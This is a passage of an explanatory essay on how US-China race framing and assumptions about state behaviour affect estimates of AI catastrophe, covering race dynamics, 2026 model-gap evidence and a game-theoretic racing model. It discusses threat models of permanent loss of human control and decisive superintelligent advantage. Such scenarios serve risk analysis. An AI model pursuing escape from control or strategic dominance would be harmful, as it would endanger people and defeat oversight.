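# Geopolitical framing and priors about state behaviour in estimates of AI catastrophic risk

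## What is being estimated, and where the race framing came from

An AI catastrophe is mass death, or a permanent loss of human control, caused by AI systems, their misuse or a war over them. Researchers, forecasters and officials cannot estimate its probability from the technology alone. A system that a careful developer would test for a year may be released after a month if a government wants it sooner. So anyone who makes an estimate has to assume something about how states will behave, and they often adopt the existing framing of a "race with China".

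The race framing describes AI development as a contest that one country must win before its rival does. The prize varies with the speaker, but often it is artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people, or superintelligence, which would be far more capable than any human in nearly every field. Sometimes it is only a larger share of the world market for chips and software. Someone who adopts the phrase without checking which prize the speaker means may add a great deal of risk to an estimate, or hardly any.

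### How state behaviour can change the risk

Most people think of haste as the route from an AI race to catastrophe. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that AGI is faster and easier to develop without regard for safety. A developer who fears coming second therefore has a reason to skip safety work. A race also shortens the time left for work on alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend. It draws money and staff away from that work, makes it harder for Americans and Chinese to collaborate on it, and encourages secrecy that keeps outsiders from objecting. Even otherwise responsible people may cut corners if they believe that a rival is about to gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough for lasting dominance over all others.

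AI could also lead to catastrophe through war, even if every AI system does what its makers want. Military AI leaves leaders less time to decide in a crisis, and a weaker nuclear power might be tempted to automate its launch decisions. Software is also harder to count than missiles, so two governments may each believe they would win. A government that expects to fall permanently behind may prefer to strike while it can. Rendall and colleagues have doubts about this last step, because China and the United States both have nuclear weapons, and because officials who regard superintelligence as science fiction are unlikely to fight over it. War could also have a more ordinary trigger. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University argues in *Beyond the AI Race* that where trust is low, one government may mistake an AI malfunction for a deliberate attack and have very little time to find out otherwise.

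The remaining route is concentration of power after somebody wins the race. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whose 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* urged the United States to compete fiercely, feared that superintelligence could make totalitarian rule permanent. Rendall and colleagues call this fear reasonable but add that an American monopoly could empower dictators within the United States. They give the subject only a few lines, compared with pages on haste and war. Lasting tyranny is also not quite the same as mass death or the loss of human control, so it adds to the risk of an AI catastrophe only to the extent that the winner kills on that scale or gives machines power that nobody can take back.

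These routes can have opposite effects on risk, and the best argument for racing depends on that. Aschenbrenner argued that a country with a healthy lead can give up part of it to work on safety, while a country level with its rival cannot. If he is right, some acceleration now would allow more caution later and keep the power out of worse hands, but otherwise it would only make development more hurried.

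### Priors, evidence and signals

A prior is the probability a person gives a claim before counting the evidence at hand. A common way to set one is to choose a reference class, the set of past cases similar enough to the present one, and use its base rate, the share of those cases in which the outcome occurred. New evidence then shifts the probability by an amount that depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

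Suppose a buyer wonders whether an old house has dry rot. Surveyors have found rot in one in five houses of that age in the district, so the base rate is 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. The buyer then notices a musty smell in the hall. If 60% of the houses with rot smell musty and 30% of the sound ones do, the likelihood ratio is 2. Bayes' rule, in its odds form, is a single multiplication:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

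One quarter times two is one half, so the odds are now 1 to 2, and the probability is 1 in 3, or 33%. Counting houses gives the same answer. Of 100 houses, 20 have rot, and 12 of those smell musty. The other 80 are sound, and 24 of those smell musty, so 12 of the 36 musty houses have rot.

The smell doubled the odds of a problem, but the house is still probably sound. A buyer who started with all the houses in the country would have used a different base rate and reached a different answer. That disagreement is easy to settle for houses, but not for governments and a technology without a close precedent. People who agree on every recent fact may still reach different estimates because they started from different historical cases.

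Much of the evidence about governments comes from their own statements. A statement is cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by making it, so that sincere and insincere speakers can both make it. Its likelihood ratio is then close to 1, and it should change an estimate very little, however dramatic it sounds. A costly signal is an act that a state would lose too much by taking unless it had the intention the act signals. A promise of restraint is usually cheap talk, whereas letting foreign inspectors into data centres is a costly signal because they could expose a government that means to cheat.

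A state's actions can also mislead observers about its intentions because of the security dilemma, in which one state's steps to protect itself make another feel threatened and respond in kind. In *Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor*, an opinion piece for the Chinese state weekly *Beijing Review*, Paraná (2026) argues that American restrictions strengthen China's drive for self-reliance, and that Chinese advances then persuade Washington that it needs tighter restrictions and faster development. This spiral can occur even if no one wants it, so conduct that looks like racing is weaker evidence of a wish to race than it first appears.

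### Race language in Washington

American fears of losing an AI race to China emerged in 2017, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. The article blames much of the race framing on industry lobbying, and its choice of episodes reflects that argument. In 2017 China's State Council published its New Generation AI Development Plan, which aimed to make China a world leader in AI by 2030. American technology and defence circles reacted at once. In a sponsored article in *The Atlantic*, the contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS described a technological contest at least as consequential as the space race. By 2019 the defence secretary, Mark Esper, was citing China's ambitions when he asked technology companies to work with the military.

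The metaphor is older. For *Mainframes*, researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) searched more than 4,000 English-language articles published between 2012 and 2019 by Reuters, *Defense One* and *Foreign Affairs* for descriptions of AI as a competition. The number of such articles grew over the period, but their share of all articles on AI peaked in 2015, two years before the Chinese plan. The count includes rivalry between companies and phrases as mild as a "battle for talent", so it is not evidence that anyone in 2015 feared China. It does suggest that writers used the race framing before they applied it to China. Most of them used it to explain the state of the world. In the United States, the people who most often used it to argue for policy changes came from the technology sector, the Senate and the Department of Defense.

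In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, chaired by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, warned that "China's plans, resources and progress should concern all Americans". The commission wanted more federal research money, a fivefold rise in the Pentagon's spending on AI and tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment. The Biden administration imposed broad controls on chips and equipment in October 2022. Up to this point the contest was mainly about economic and military leadership, which countries gain and lose by degrees.

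The race framing changed with the prospect of AGI. Transformer reports that after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, senior officials grew more concerned about AGI, and the idea spread in policy circles that it was close, would arrive suddenly, and would give lasting dominance to whoever got there first. A government that believes this can justify almost any gamble when it thinks AGI is near. In its 2024 report to Congress, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. This comes close to asking for a state-directed sprint, meaning a government-led effort to get there first at the expense of other aims, including safety. But the recommendation was advice to Congress, so it does not show what the government decided to do.

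The Trump administration kept the word "race" but changed what winning means. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025, *Winning the Race*, opens by placing the United States in "a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. Yet Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction", and David Sacks, then the president's AI czar, defined victory as a world that "runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's". A contest over whose chips and software other countries buy gives competitors little reason to risk everything on an untested system. It can still weaken safety, though less dramatically, because the plan also calls for removing regulatory barriers.

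By September 2026, Donald Trump's standard answer to calls for an AI slowdown was that the United States was in a race with China. On 12 September, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, asked AI companies to slow the pace at which they improve their models. The next day, Trump told reporters that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins". He also conceded that "we can put guardrails" and suggested that winning would itself help with the risks, according to *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News. NPR's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (Duster, 2026) quotes Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, as saying that if Congress rushed to regulate, "we will lose the race to China".

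Trump took the argument to the United Nations on 22 September, where he rejected international oversight as a "globalist scheme", as Roytburg (2026) reported in *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*. In the same speech, he promised that the United States would go on leading "safely and responsibly", according to *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026) by Xinhua, China's state news agency. Four days later, just after a summit with Xi Jinping, he ruled out working with China on AI. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he said, according to Al Jazeera's *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026).

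During these weeks, Trump was using "super intelligence" as a new name for AI as a whole, "because it's not artificial", as he explained in remarks that appear in The New Indian Express' *Trump touts AI self-regulation at tech leaders meet* (2026). In November the menu on the White House website, visible above the White House's *ICYMI* (2026), listed "Lead the World in SI" first among the administration's priorities. The slogan doesn't show that the administration planned to build a system beyond human ability, though an estimator could easily misread it as declaring a race to superintelligence.

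### The race metaphor in Chinese official media

Chinese official outlets mostly reject the race metaphor, but in different ways. Asked about the global AI race on 5 June 2026, foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said that AI should not be owned by major countries, still less "dominated by contest and ...". Xinhua's *AI not owned by major countries* (2026) reported the remark alongside a list of Chinese initiatives for international cooperation. The state-run tabloid *Global Times* put the same words under a headline about "Western hype" in *AI should not be owned by major countries* (2026).

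By September some of the commentary was sharper. In *US Tug-Of-War to Slow AI Designed to Contain China* (2026), published by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, Chinese experts argued that the Americans who wanted to slow AI down and those who wanted to press on both aimed to contain China and preserve American technological hegemony. This account does describe a contest, but one run by Washington. Paraná is closer to the American view and accepts that AI matters too much to both countries for competition to soften. But he objects that "race" hides how far each country's AI depends on science, supply chains and open-source software that cross borders. He also argues that the word can bring about what it describes, because if each side assumes that restraint only lets the other get ahead, acceleration starts to look rational to both.

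Mao's statement deserves the same discount as Trump's. A government secretly racing to build AGI could have said the same things, and a country that is behind has an additional reason to advocate openness. Trump was arguing against regulation at home, and talk of a race helps that argument whether or not anyone in his government expects AGI soon. The two governments use strikingly different vocabulary, but this is weak evidence of what either intends to build.

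### Whether the framing is accurate, and whether it should move an estimate

Whether the race framing is accurate depends on whether the two governments are trying to reach AGI or superintelligence before each other, and on what they would give up to do so. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the race is under way. They do not yet see the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and China is not obviously talking or acting, at least in public, as if it meant to reach superintelligence first. A defender of the framing can reply that a secret programme would look much the same from outside, and that companies can race while their governments hesitate.

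How much the race framing should move a risk estimate depends on how much more likely a catastrophe is with a race than without one. Suppose, using invented figures, that the risk is 6% with a race and 4% without. If arguments about Chinese intentions raise someone's confidence that there is a race from 50% to 90%, their total risk estimate should rise from 5% to 5.8%. If the risks were instead 20% and 2%, the same change in confidence would raise the total from 11% to about 18%.

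If the prior already came from a history of great-power rivalry, adjusting it for the race framing may count the race twice, even if the framing is accurate. A framing that is false today may still justify a large adjustment because it could become true. Rendall and colleagues warn that China, even if it is not racing now, may feel compelled to start once enough people in Washington talk and act as though it were.

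## Choosing the actors and the contest: two countries, several companies or many states

The sentence "the US and China are racing to AGI" contains at least five claims. People tend to accept or reject them together, but some could be true and others false, so each needs its own evidence.

1. There is a finish line. This is right if some level of capability would give its first owner a sudden jump in military or scientific power. It is wrong if power keeps building up release by release and no level settles anything.
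2. The winner keeps the lead. A lag that grew after each breakthrough would support this. Rivals who reproduced every breakthrough within months would count against it.
3. There are only two contestants. That fits a world in which every other country is far behind and also unable to hinder the leaders. It fits badly if other countries control something that both leaders need.
4. Governments are the contestants. The evidence to look for is officials who choose the big training runs, pay for them and keep them secret. If companies hurry mainly because of competitors down the road, the claim is in trouble.
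5. Both sides want the same prize. If so, both should put their scarcest chips into the most capable general system they can build. A country that preferred cheap models and robots, even with chips to spare, would be after something else.

The first two claims are relevant to how much a government would risk to come first, and the other three determine whose behaviour an estimator has to predict.

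### No finish line, and knowledge that leaks

In *The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026), the law professors Arbel and Tokson argue that the AI race has no finish line. The space race ended with the Moon landing, but countries can keep adding military AI capabilities indefinitely. Even before computers, new weapons spread quickly to other countries with the means to build them. A country could win for good only by using a temporary lead to conquer its rival, wreck its capacity for AI research or frighten it into permanent submission.

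Arbel and Tokson offer this as a reason to drop the metaphor, but it also describes a finish line. If some future system made conquest easy, the first country to build it could end the contest. So the first claim depends heavily on the second, which is about whether a leader can get far enough ahead and stay there long enough to use the advantage.

They think not, because knowledge about AI leaks. Their main example is o1, which OpenAI released in September 2024. It was the company's first "reasoning" model, which works through a problem at length before it answers. Researchers had long suspected that extra computation at this stage would bring new abilities, but nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the idea would work at scale. OpenAI said little about its methods, but competitors learned from the release that the idea worked, and they moved people and money onto it. Four months later the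 Chinese company DeepSeek had mastered the same approach and released R1. A follower can skip most of the dead ends that the leader had to explore before making the discovery.

Followers can also learn directly from the leader's product through distillation, in which developers train one model on the answers of a stronger one. Arbel and Tokson cite Anthropic's account of campaigns by DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, which involved more than 16 million exchanges through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts. By September 2026 Anthropic had intercepted nearly 200 million exchanges that it linked to suspected distillation, according to The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026). Distillation could undercut American limits on chip sales, as Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) pointed out, because copying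 a model's abilities takes less computing power than developing them independently.

Some technological leads last for decades. Arbel and Tokson cite stealth aircraft and extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the finest patterns on chips. They argue that those leads depend on factories, enormous capital and unwritten know-how, while AI advances spread through papers, public interfaces and researchers who change jobs. This is only partly convincing. The most advanced AI runs on chips made in such factories, and both o1 and distillation leaked because a company had put its model on sale. A developer that didn't release its best model would close those two channels, and a rival would have to rely on spies and departing staff. Arbel and Tokson expect espionage, and they consider security at American AI companies often too weak to stop a capable state.

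Events in late 2026 suggest that companies and governments can reduce the leaks. Z.AI, a leading Chinese developer, missed the planned November release of its next flagship, partly because American safeguards against distillation had improved, according to anonymous sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). On 19 November an American rule took effect that restricts Chinese companies' use of large numbers of advanced chips in overseas data centres. Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double from six months to a year or more if it loses access to those chips. The News International reported that DeepSeek's researchers estimated in October that they were three to six months behind the best American models, and that this lag could grow to nine months if they lost distillation completely. On that estimate,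 losing distillation would add three to six months to the lag, which would hurt China but not put it out of the contest.

### How a small lead could become decisive

If AI can improve itself, a lead of even a few months might be decisive. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner predicts that superintelligence will bring "a decisive economic and military advantage". He expects AGI to take over AI research and speed it up, leading to superintelligence about a year later, on the timetable in *Summary of Situational Awareness*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum. The superintelligent researchers would then make decades of military progress very quickly. *Situational Awareness* compares this to the Gulf War of 1991, in which an American-led coalition with a 20- to 30-year technological lead destroyed the world's fourth-largest army in a 100-hour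 ground war and lost 292 people.

Some arithmetic makes the argument easier to test. Suppose that capability doubles every *d* months and that the follower is *L* months behind. Then:

leader's capability ÷ follower's capability = 2^(*L*/*d*)

In an invented example where capability doubles every seven months, a leader seven months ahead is twice as capable as the follower. If AI researchers cut the doubling time to one month and the lag stays the same, the leader is 128 times as capable. Nobody has a good unit for capability in this sense, but a lead that looks small in months can become very large in capability if progress speeds up and the lag doesn't shrink.

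The Gulf War standard is demanding, though. For a seven-month lead to equal 20 years of progress at the old speed, research would have to run about 34 times faster. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, think a century of technological progress in a decade is likely if developers keep scaling AI without agreeing to slow down. At that speed, ten times the old one, a seven-month lead is worth about six years of progress, which would be a serious military advantage but perhaps not an overwhelming one.

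Arbel and Tokson doubt that self-improvement would produce even this. They argue that returns in technology usually diminish and that AI has so far been no exception, since each large multiplication of computing power has produced a similar, fixed improvement. Hardware and electricity would then become the bottlenecks, and rivals would catch up soon after their own systems began to improve themselves. The formula partly supports this argument. If progress slows, *d* gets longer and the ratio falls back towards 1. If progress is steadily exponential, the ratio stays constant, so the follower neither catches up nor falls further behind. The ratio keeps growing only if progress is faster than exponential. But a leader who wanted to disarm a rival would not need a permanent lead, and a large enough lead for one year might be sufficient.

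Whether a year would be enough depends on nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues cite Aschenbrenner and *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, among others, for the fear that AI could find an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers or build an impenetrable missile defence. The political scientist James Fearon expects countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Arbel and Tokson add that many Chinese nuclear systems are not connected to any network. The Gulf War does not help answer the question, because Iraq had no nuclear weapons and the coalition withdrew and left Saddam Hussein in power. Nobody has evidence about what a superintelligence could do to a nuclear deterrent, so confident answers in either direction deserve suspicion.

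For an estimate of risk, however, what officials believe about the race may matter more than whether they are right. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang warn that officials might "tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control" rather than fall behind a rival. Arbel and Tokson concede that superintelligence could bring enormous strategic advantages, but they object that nobody yet knows how to align such a system, so the first country to build it might get a disaster instead.

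### The American lead in 2026

If AI systems doing AI research were already turning small leads into large ones, Chinese models should be falling further behind. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one index to compare models. On that index, every model at the frontier from 2023 to the end of 2025 was American, and Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

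Estimates of how far Chinese models trailed US ones in 2026 differ, sometimes for the same model. In April the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and put it about eight months behind. The results DeepSeek chose to publish implied a gap of about two months. DeepSeek estimated three to six months in its technical paper, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*.

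Most of this disagreement is about which tests to use. On GPQA-Diamond, a well-known set of science questions, DeepSeek's model scored 90% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 96%. On PortBench, a programming test that CAISI built and has not published, the scores were 44% and 78%. A test cannot show a large gap if every good model gets nearly full marks, and developers can prepare for a public test in a way they can't for a private one. CAISI also fixed its list of tests in advance, which makes its figure more trustworthy than DeepSeek's.

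To combine the tests, CAISI assigns each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ. The model's chance of solving the task is σ(θ − δ), where σ is a curve that converts the difference into a probability. CAISI reports ability on a scale where 200 extra points triple the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so on a task that the Chinese model solves half the time, the American one should succeed about 93% of the time.

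That seems to conflict with the headline that the gap "has effectively closed". Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* (2026) attributes the phrase to Stanford's 2026 AI Index and gives Anthropic's lead in March as 2.7%. In October, the state newspaper's report *China narrowing AI gap with US* (China Daily, 2026) put the gap at around 3%. A percentage difference in scores can't be converted into months, and it will look small wherever the tests are easy.

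A sensible working figure for the American lead in released models in 2026 is four to eight months, with a smaller gap in everyday coding and a larger one in long, difficult tasks. The best evidence that the lead has vanished is Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July. It beat the leading Anthropic and OpenAI models of the time at front-end coding, the part of programming that users see, in tests described in Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). But it was significantly weaker than the newest frontier models in hacking tests by the British and American government institutes, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The British institute had already found that leading open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were four to seven months behind on such tasks, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025, according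 to the newsletter Import AI (2026). Most leading Chinese models are open-weight, so this is a reasonable guide to China's position.

So the lag did not grow in the first half of the year, even though AI coding agents had by then taken on what Rendall and colleagues call a crucial role in AI engineering. This may not count against Aschenbrenner, because the gap in capability matters as well as the lag in time. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have been four months behind the best closed ones on average. Epoch AI puts the capability gap at eight points on its index, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released roughly eight months apart. At the end of 2025, the best Chinese model in Epoch's data was about nine points behind the best American one. The two comparisons cover slightly different groups of models, but they suggest that followers cut their lag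 in months while the capability gap hardly changed. That would happen if the whole field sped up and the leaks sped up with it.

Analysts at the Council on Foreign Relations thought in the spring that the real gap might be widening, because American companies were using AI to develop their next models. Public tests can't rule this out, because CAISI compares released models and a lead gained this way would show up first in unreleased ones.

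### Companies as the contestants

Competition among American companies can explain much of the hurry in American AI without reference to China. The American frontier is largely a contest between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, as Gul (2026) argues in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*. The release dates in Epoch AI's data show how close the contest is. OpenAI released GPT-5.1 on 13 November 2025, followed by Google with Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November, Anthropic with Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November, and OpenAI with GPT-5.2 on 11 December. The four models were within about four points of each other. For a manager at any of the three companies who feared coming second, the two American rivals were closer than any Chinese developer.

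Dates alone don't prove a motive, and companies also like to release products before the end of the year. But competition between companies and a race with China should lead to different behaviour. If American developers are hurrying because of China, they should slow down when Chinese releases slip and speed up when a strong Chinese model appears. A Chinese delay should make no difference if they are hurrying because of each other. Z.AI's missed deadline in November 2026 is a small natural experiment, although it will take several more to conclude much. Arbel and Tokson suspect that for some developers the race with China is partly "a convenient alibi" for giving safety a low priority.

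China has far more developers. Gul lists more than a dozen companies with their own model families and describes them as competing with one another as fiercely as with foreigners. DeepSeek began as a side project at a hedge fund, and Z.AI came out of Tsinghua University. Meituan, a food-delivery company, released a model in June 2026 that it had trained entirely on Chinese chips. By the end of the month, the model was among the three most used on OpenRouter, a marketplace for models. So many competing companies are hard to reconcile with a single national project, since a government in a desperate hurry would probably pool its scarce chips rather than let them spread across dozens of firms.

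In a joint report, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and its partners in Congress make the case that the Chinese government is behind all this. They describe the release of open-weight models as a deliberate, state-funded Chinese plan to make other countries rely on Chinese technology, and they compare it to the spread of Huawei's cheap equipment through American telephone networks. The chairmen who signed the report wanted Congress to act, and its tone is accusatory. Still, the Chinese state does fund and support Chinese developers, which counts in favour of the fourth claim.

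They count much less in favour of the fifth. A government that wants other countries to depend on its software has good reason to give good models away, but one that expects the first AGI to dominate the world has a strong reason to keep its best models secret. So if the committee is right about the strategy, China is competing as a state, but for a quite different prize from the one in the race framing.

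### Several Chinese races, and the countries in between

In Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, Kyle Chan argues that American companies are preoccupied with AGI, while Chinese ones mostly compete on efficiency, adoption and physical integration. Efficiency means getting more out of limited chips, for example by storing a model's numbers with less precision so that it needs half the memory. Adoption means offering free models that developers everywhere build on, with paid services to follow. Physical integration covers driverless taxis, delivery drones, phones that can operate their own apps, and thousands of humanoid robots. Chan names Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, and Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, as prominent exceptions who do talk about AGI.

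These exceptions make it harder to rule out a Chinese AGI effort, because DeepSeek and Alibaba are two of the country's strongest developers. By Chan's explanation, Chinese companies concentrate on efficiency partly because American export controls leave them short of chips. Their present behaviour is therefore weaker evidence about their aims than it seems, since companies that wanted to race but lacked the chips would behave in much the same way. Beijing's response when chips became available is a better test. After Washington relaxed its controls on Nvidia's H200 chips, Beijing limited imports of them to protect its own chip industry. That decision fits a government that expects a long contest and wants to stop depending on American suppliers much better than one that believes AGI is close and that the first to reach it wins everything.

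Rapley (2026), in *America and China are stuck in different AI races*, describes the Americans as sprinters and the Chinese as marathon runners. According to Rapley, Beijing worries a good deal about AI and has a more formal system of regulation than Washington, but does not intend to slow down just because Americans fear losing control of their own systems. An estimator should not assume that China's different goal makes its AI development safe. Cheap models that anyone can download, with safeguards that users can remove, may add to the risk of misuse even if no Chinese developer ever tries to build a superintelligence.

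The two-country picture also leaves out places that could not win the contest but can change its pace. Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, and a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest of them. Southeast Asia has mattered more than its own models would suggest, because Chinese developers rent American chips in data centres there. Moonshot recently cancelled a $150 million deal for computing power in Indonesia, according to The News International. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that counted 72 AGI projects in 37 countries. Few of those projects can match the leaders today, but Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware. There may then be many more than two contestants, though probably not soon.

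### What is lost by treating a state as one mind

"China wants" and "America has decided" are convenient shorthand, but for most of AI development they obscure who makes the choices. They do little harm when one government makes the decision, such as whether to launch a missile or ban an export.

Chip policy is easier to explain if we treat each country as several actors. A United States determined to win at all costs would be unlikely to sell H200s to its rival and then tighten the rules on overseas data centres. But American policy is influenced by officials who worry about security, officials who want exports, and companies with chips to sell. China has turned away chips that its own developers badly need. Its planners want a domestic chip industry, while its AI companies want to train models this year. The House committee even complains that American firms help supply the data on which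 Chinese developers train. It would be unwise to infer a national plan from any of these facts, because in several cases there may not be one.

The number of actors also changes the risk. Rendall and colleagues mention the "unilateralist's curse", in which several actors can each take a dangerous step alone, so the least cautious of them determines the outcome. Suppose, for illustration, that each developer has a 5% chance of releasing a system that a careful one would hold back, and that their decisions are independent. With *n* developers, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.95^*n*. That is 5% for a single national project, 14% for three companies and 46% for twelve. Real companies watch one another, so their decisions are not independent, and a single state project might be more reckless than any private firm. But replacing fifteen developers with two countries in an estimate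 makes a large, unstated assumption about risk.

The same habit makes a slowdown look simpler than it would be. Two leaders could sign an agreement quickly, but it would then have to bind dozens of companies, some of whose founders disagree with their own governments about what AI is for.

The two-country shorthand is defensible because governments can take control of private industry when they think survival is at stake, and both Washington and Beijing have the legal and practical means to do it. Competition between companies today could give way to a state-directed sprint next year, particularly if one government became convinced that its rival's AI had begun to improve itself. Estimators should ask how likely that change is and how much warning there would be.

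### Three structures to estimate under

The evidence from 2026 best fits competition that is mainly between companies, with both governments trying to tilt it in their favour. Export controls and Chinese state support matter too much for the competition to be purely commercial, but neither government consistently acts as though reaching AGI first matters more than everything else. A coordinated slowdown exists mostly as proposals. Rendall and colleagues think its success would depend on whether anyone could verify it and whether states would accept monitoring. Any of these three structures could hold by the time AI becomes much more dangerous, so it is better to estimate the risk under each than to pick one.

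| Structure | Observations that would identify it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| State-directed sprint by both countries | Officials take over or closely direct the leading developers, pool their chips and make their results secret. Washington stops selling advanced chips to China, and Beijing buys every one it can get. Governments waive safety tests to save time. | Rivalry between companies, the countries that supply chips and data centres, and prizes other than AGI |
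| Mainly company competition | Developers time releases around their nearest commercial rivals and keep up the pace when foreign competitors slip. Companies lobby against their own government's export rules. | The power of a government to step in suddenly, and the chance of a war over AI |
| Coordinated slowdown | Both governments accept monitoring of large data centres and punish their own companies for breaches. Developers hold back finished models even when a rival is ahead. | Countries and companies outside the agreement, secret projects, and better algorithms that let small groups do without large data centres |

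## Working out how a race would change the risk

Under any of these three structures, an estimator has to work out how much danger the competition adds. Researchers have studied this with game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Much of their work on AI builds on the model in *Racing to the Precipice*, a 2013 paper by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman.

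### A race in which safety costs speed

Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. The race has four steps.

1. Each team starts with a capability *c*, which stands for its skill and resources.
2. It chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
3. Precautions slow it down, so its score is *c* − *s*. The team with the highest score builds its AI first.
4. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. The other teams' precautions make no difference.

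Each team values its own safe victory at 1, a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, and a disaster at 0, where *e* is the team's enmity towards its rivals. A team with *e* = 0 doesn't mind who wins, and a team with *e* = 1 finds a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices where no team can do better by changing only its own choice. Teams could reach it gradually, each reducing its safety a little in response to the others.

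Suppose there are two teams that know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower has to make up the gap by taking fewer precautions, so it can win only with a safety level just below *s* − Δ. Winning that way is worth about *s* − Δ to it. If it lets the leader win, it gets 1 − *e* with probability *s*, which is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. So the follower holds back as long as

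(1 − *e*)*s* ≥ *s* − Δ

This simplifies to *es* ≤ Δ, or

*s* ≤ Δ/*e*

The leader wants to be as safe as it can be without tempting the follower to overtake, so it chooses Δ/*e*, or 1 if Δ/*e* is greater than 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula. With a lead of 0.3 it produces these results:

| Enmity | Leader's safety level | Chance of disaster | Value to the follower of overtaking | Value to the follower of letting the leader win |
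|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 70% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 40% | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0% | 0.7 | 0.7 |

The last two columns are equal in every row, which confirms that the leader has chosen the highest safety level it can without giving the follower a reason to overtake it. If the leader in the middle row raised its safety to 0.8, the follower could win with a safety level of 0.5, and it would prefer that to the 0.4 it would get from losing.

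Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity, but in this derivation only the follower's enmity limits how safe the leader's AI can be. If the United States is ahead of China, the safety of its AI depends on how much the US government thinks China fears an American victory.

Beliefs about the rival are therefore an input to the model. Suppose the leader in the middle row wrongly thinks its lead is 0.1. It will cut its safety to 0.2, and the chance of disaster will rise from 40% to 80% although the rival has done nothing. If it judges the lead correctly but thinks the follower's enmity is 1, the chance rises to 70%. Someone who assumes that China is hostile and nearly level will get a dangerous race from the model, but that result is not evidence for the assumption.

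### More teams and more information

Teams do not always know how their capabilities compare, so Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. When μ is large, capability decides the race and a team gains little by skipping precautions.

If nobody knows any team's capability, all *n* teams choose the same safety level *s* and each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount raises its chance of winning by that amount divided by μ, and winning instead of losing is worth *se* to the team. But it also makes its AI more dangerous in the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when *se*/μ = 1/*n*, so *s* = μ/(*en*), again capped at 1.

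The formulas for all three states of knowledge give the following chances of disaster in some invented cases:

| Case | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5, μ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1, μ = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

The model's risk is lowest when teams know nothing about any team's capability, including their own, which Armstrong and colleagues found surprising. If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take risks, so the winner is reckless only if every team is weak. If all capabilities are known, the winner can be reckless whenever the top two teams are close. Full knowledge is therefore the most dangerous state when enmity is high, but when enmity is low and μ is small, the order of these last two states can reverse,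 as in the second row.

Extra teams usually make the race more dangerous, except when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot, because a weak team is less likely to win against more competitors.

When no team knows any team's capability, including its own, the number of teams (*n*) and their enmity (*e*) enter the formula only as a product, so five companies with an enmity of 0.4 are as safe as two governments with an enmity of 1. An estimator who replaces two governments with many companies should therefore raise *n*, but should probably also lower *e*, because a company that comes second can usually stay in business.

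### Luck and better information

In this model the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) add luck in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*. In their version,
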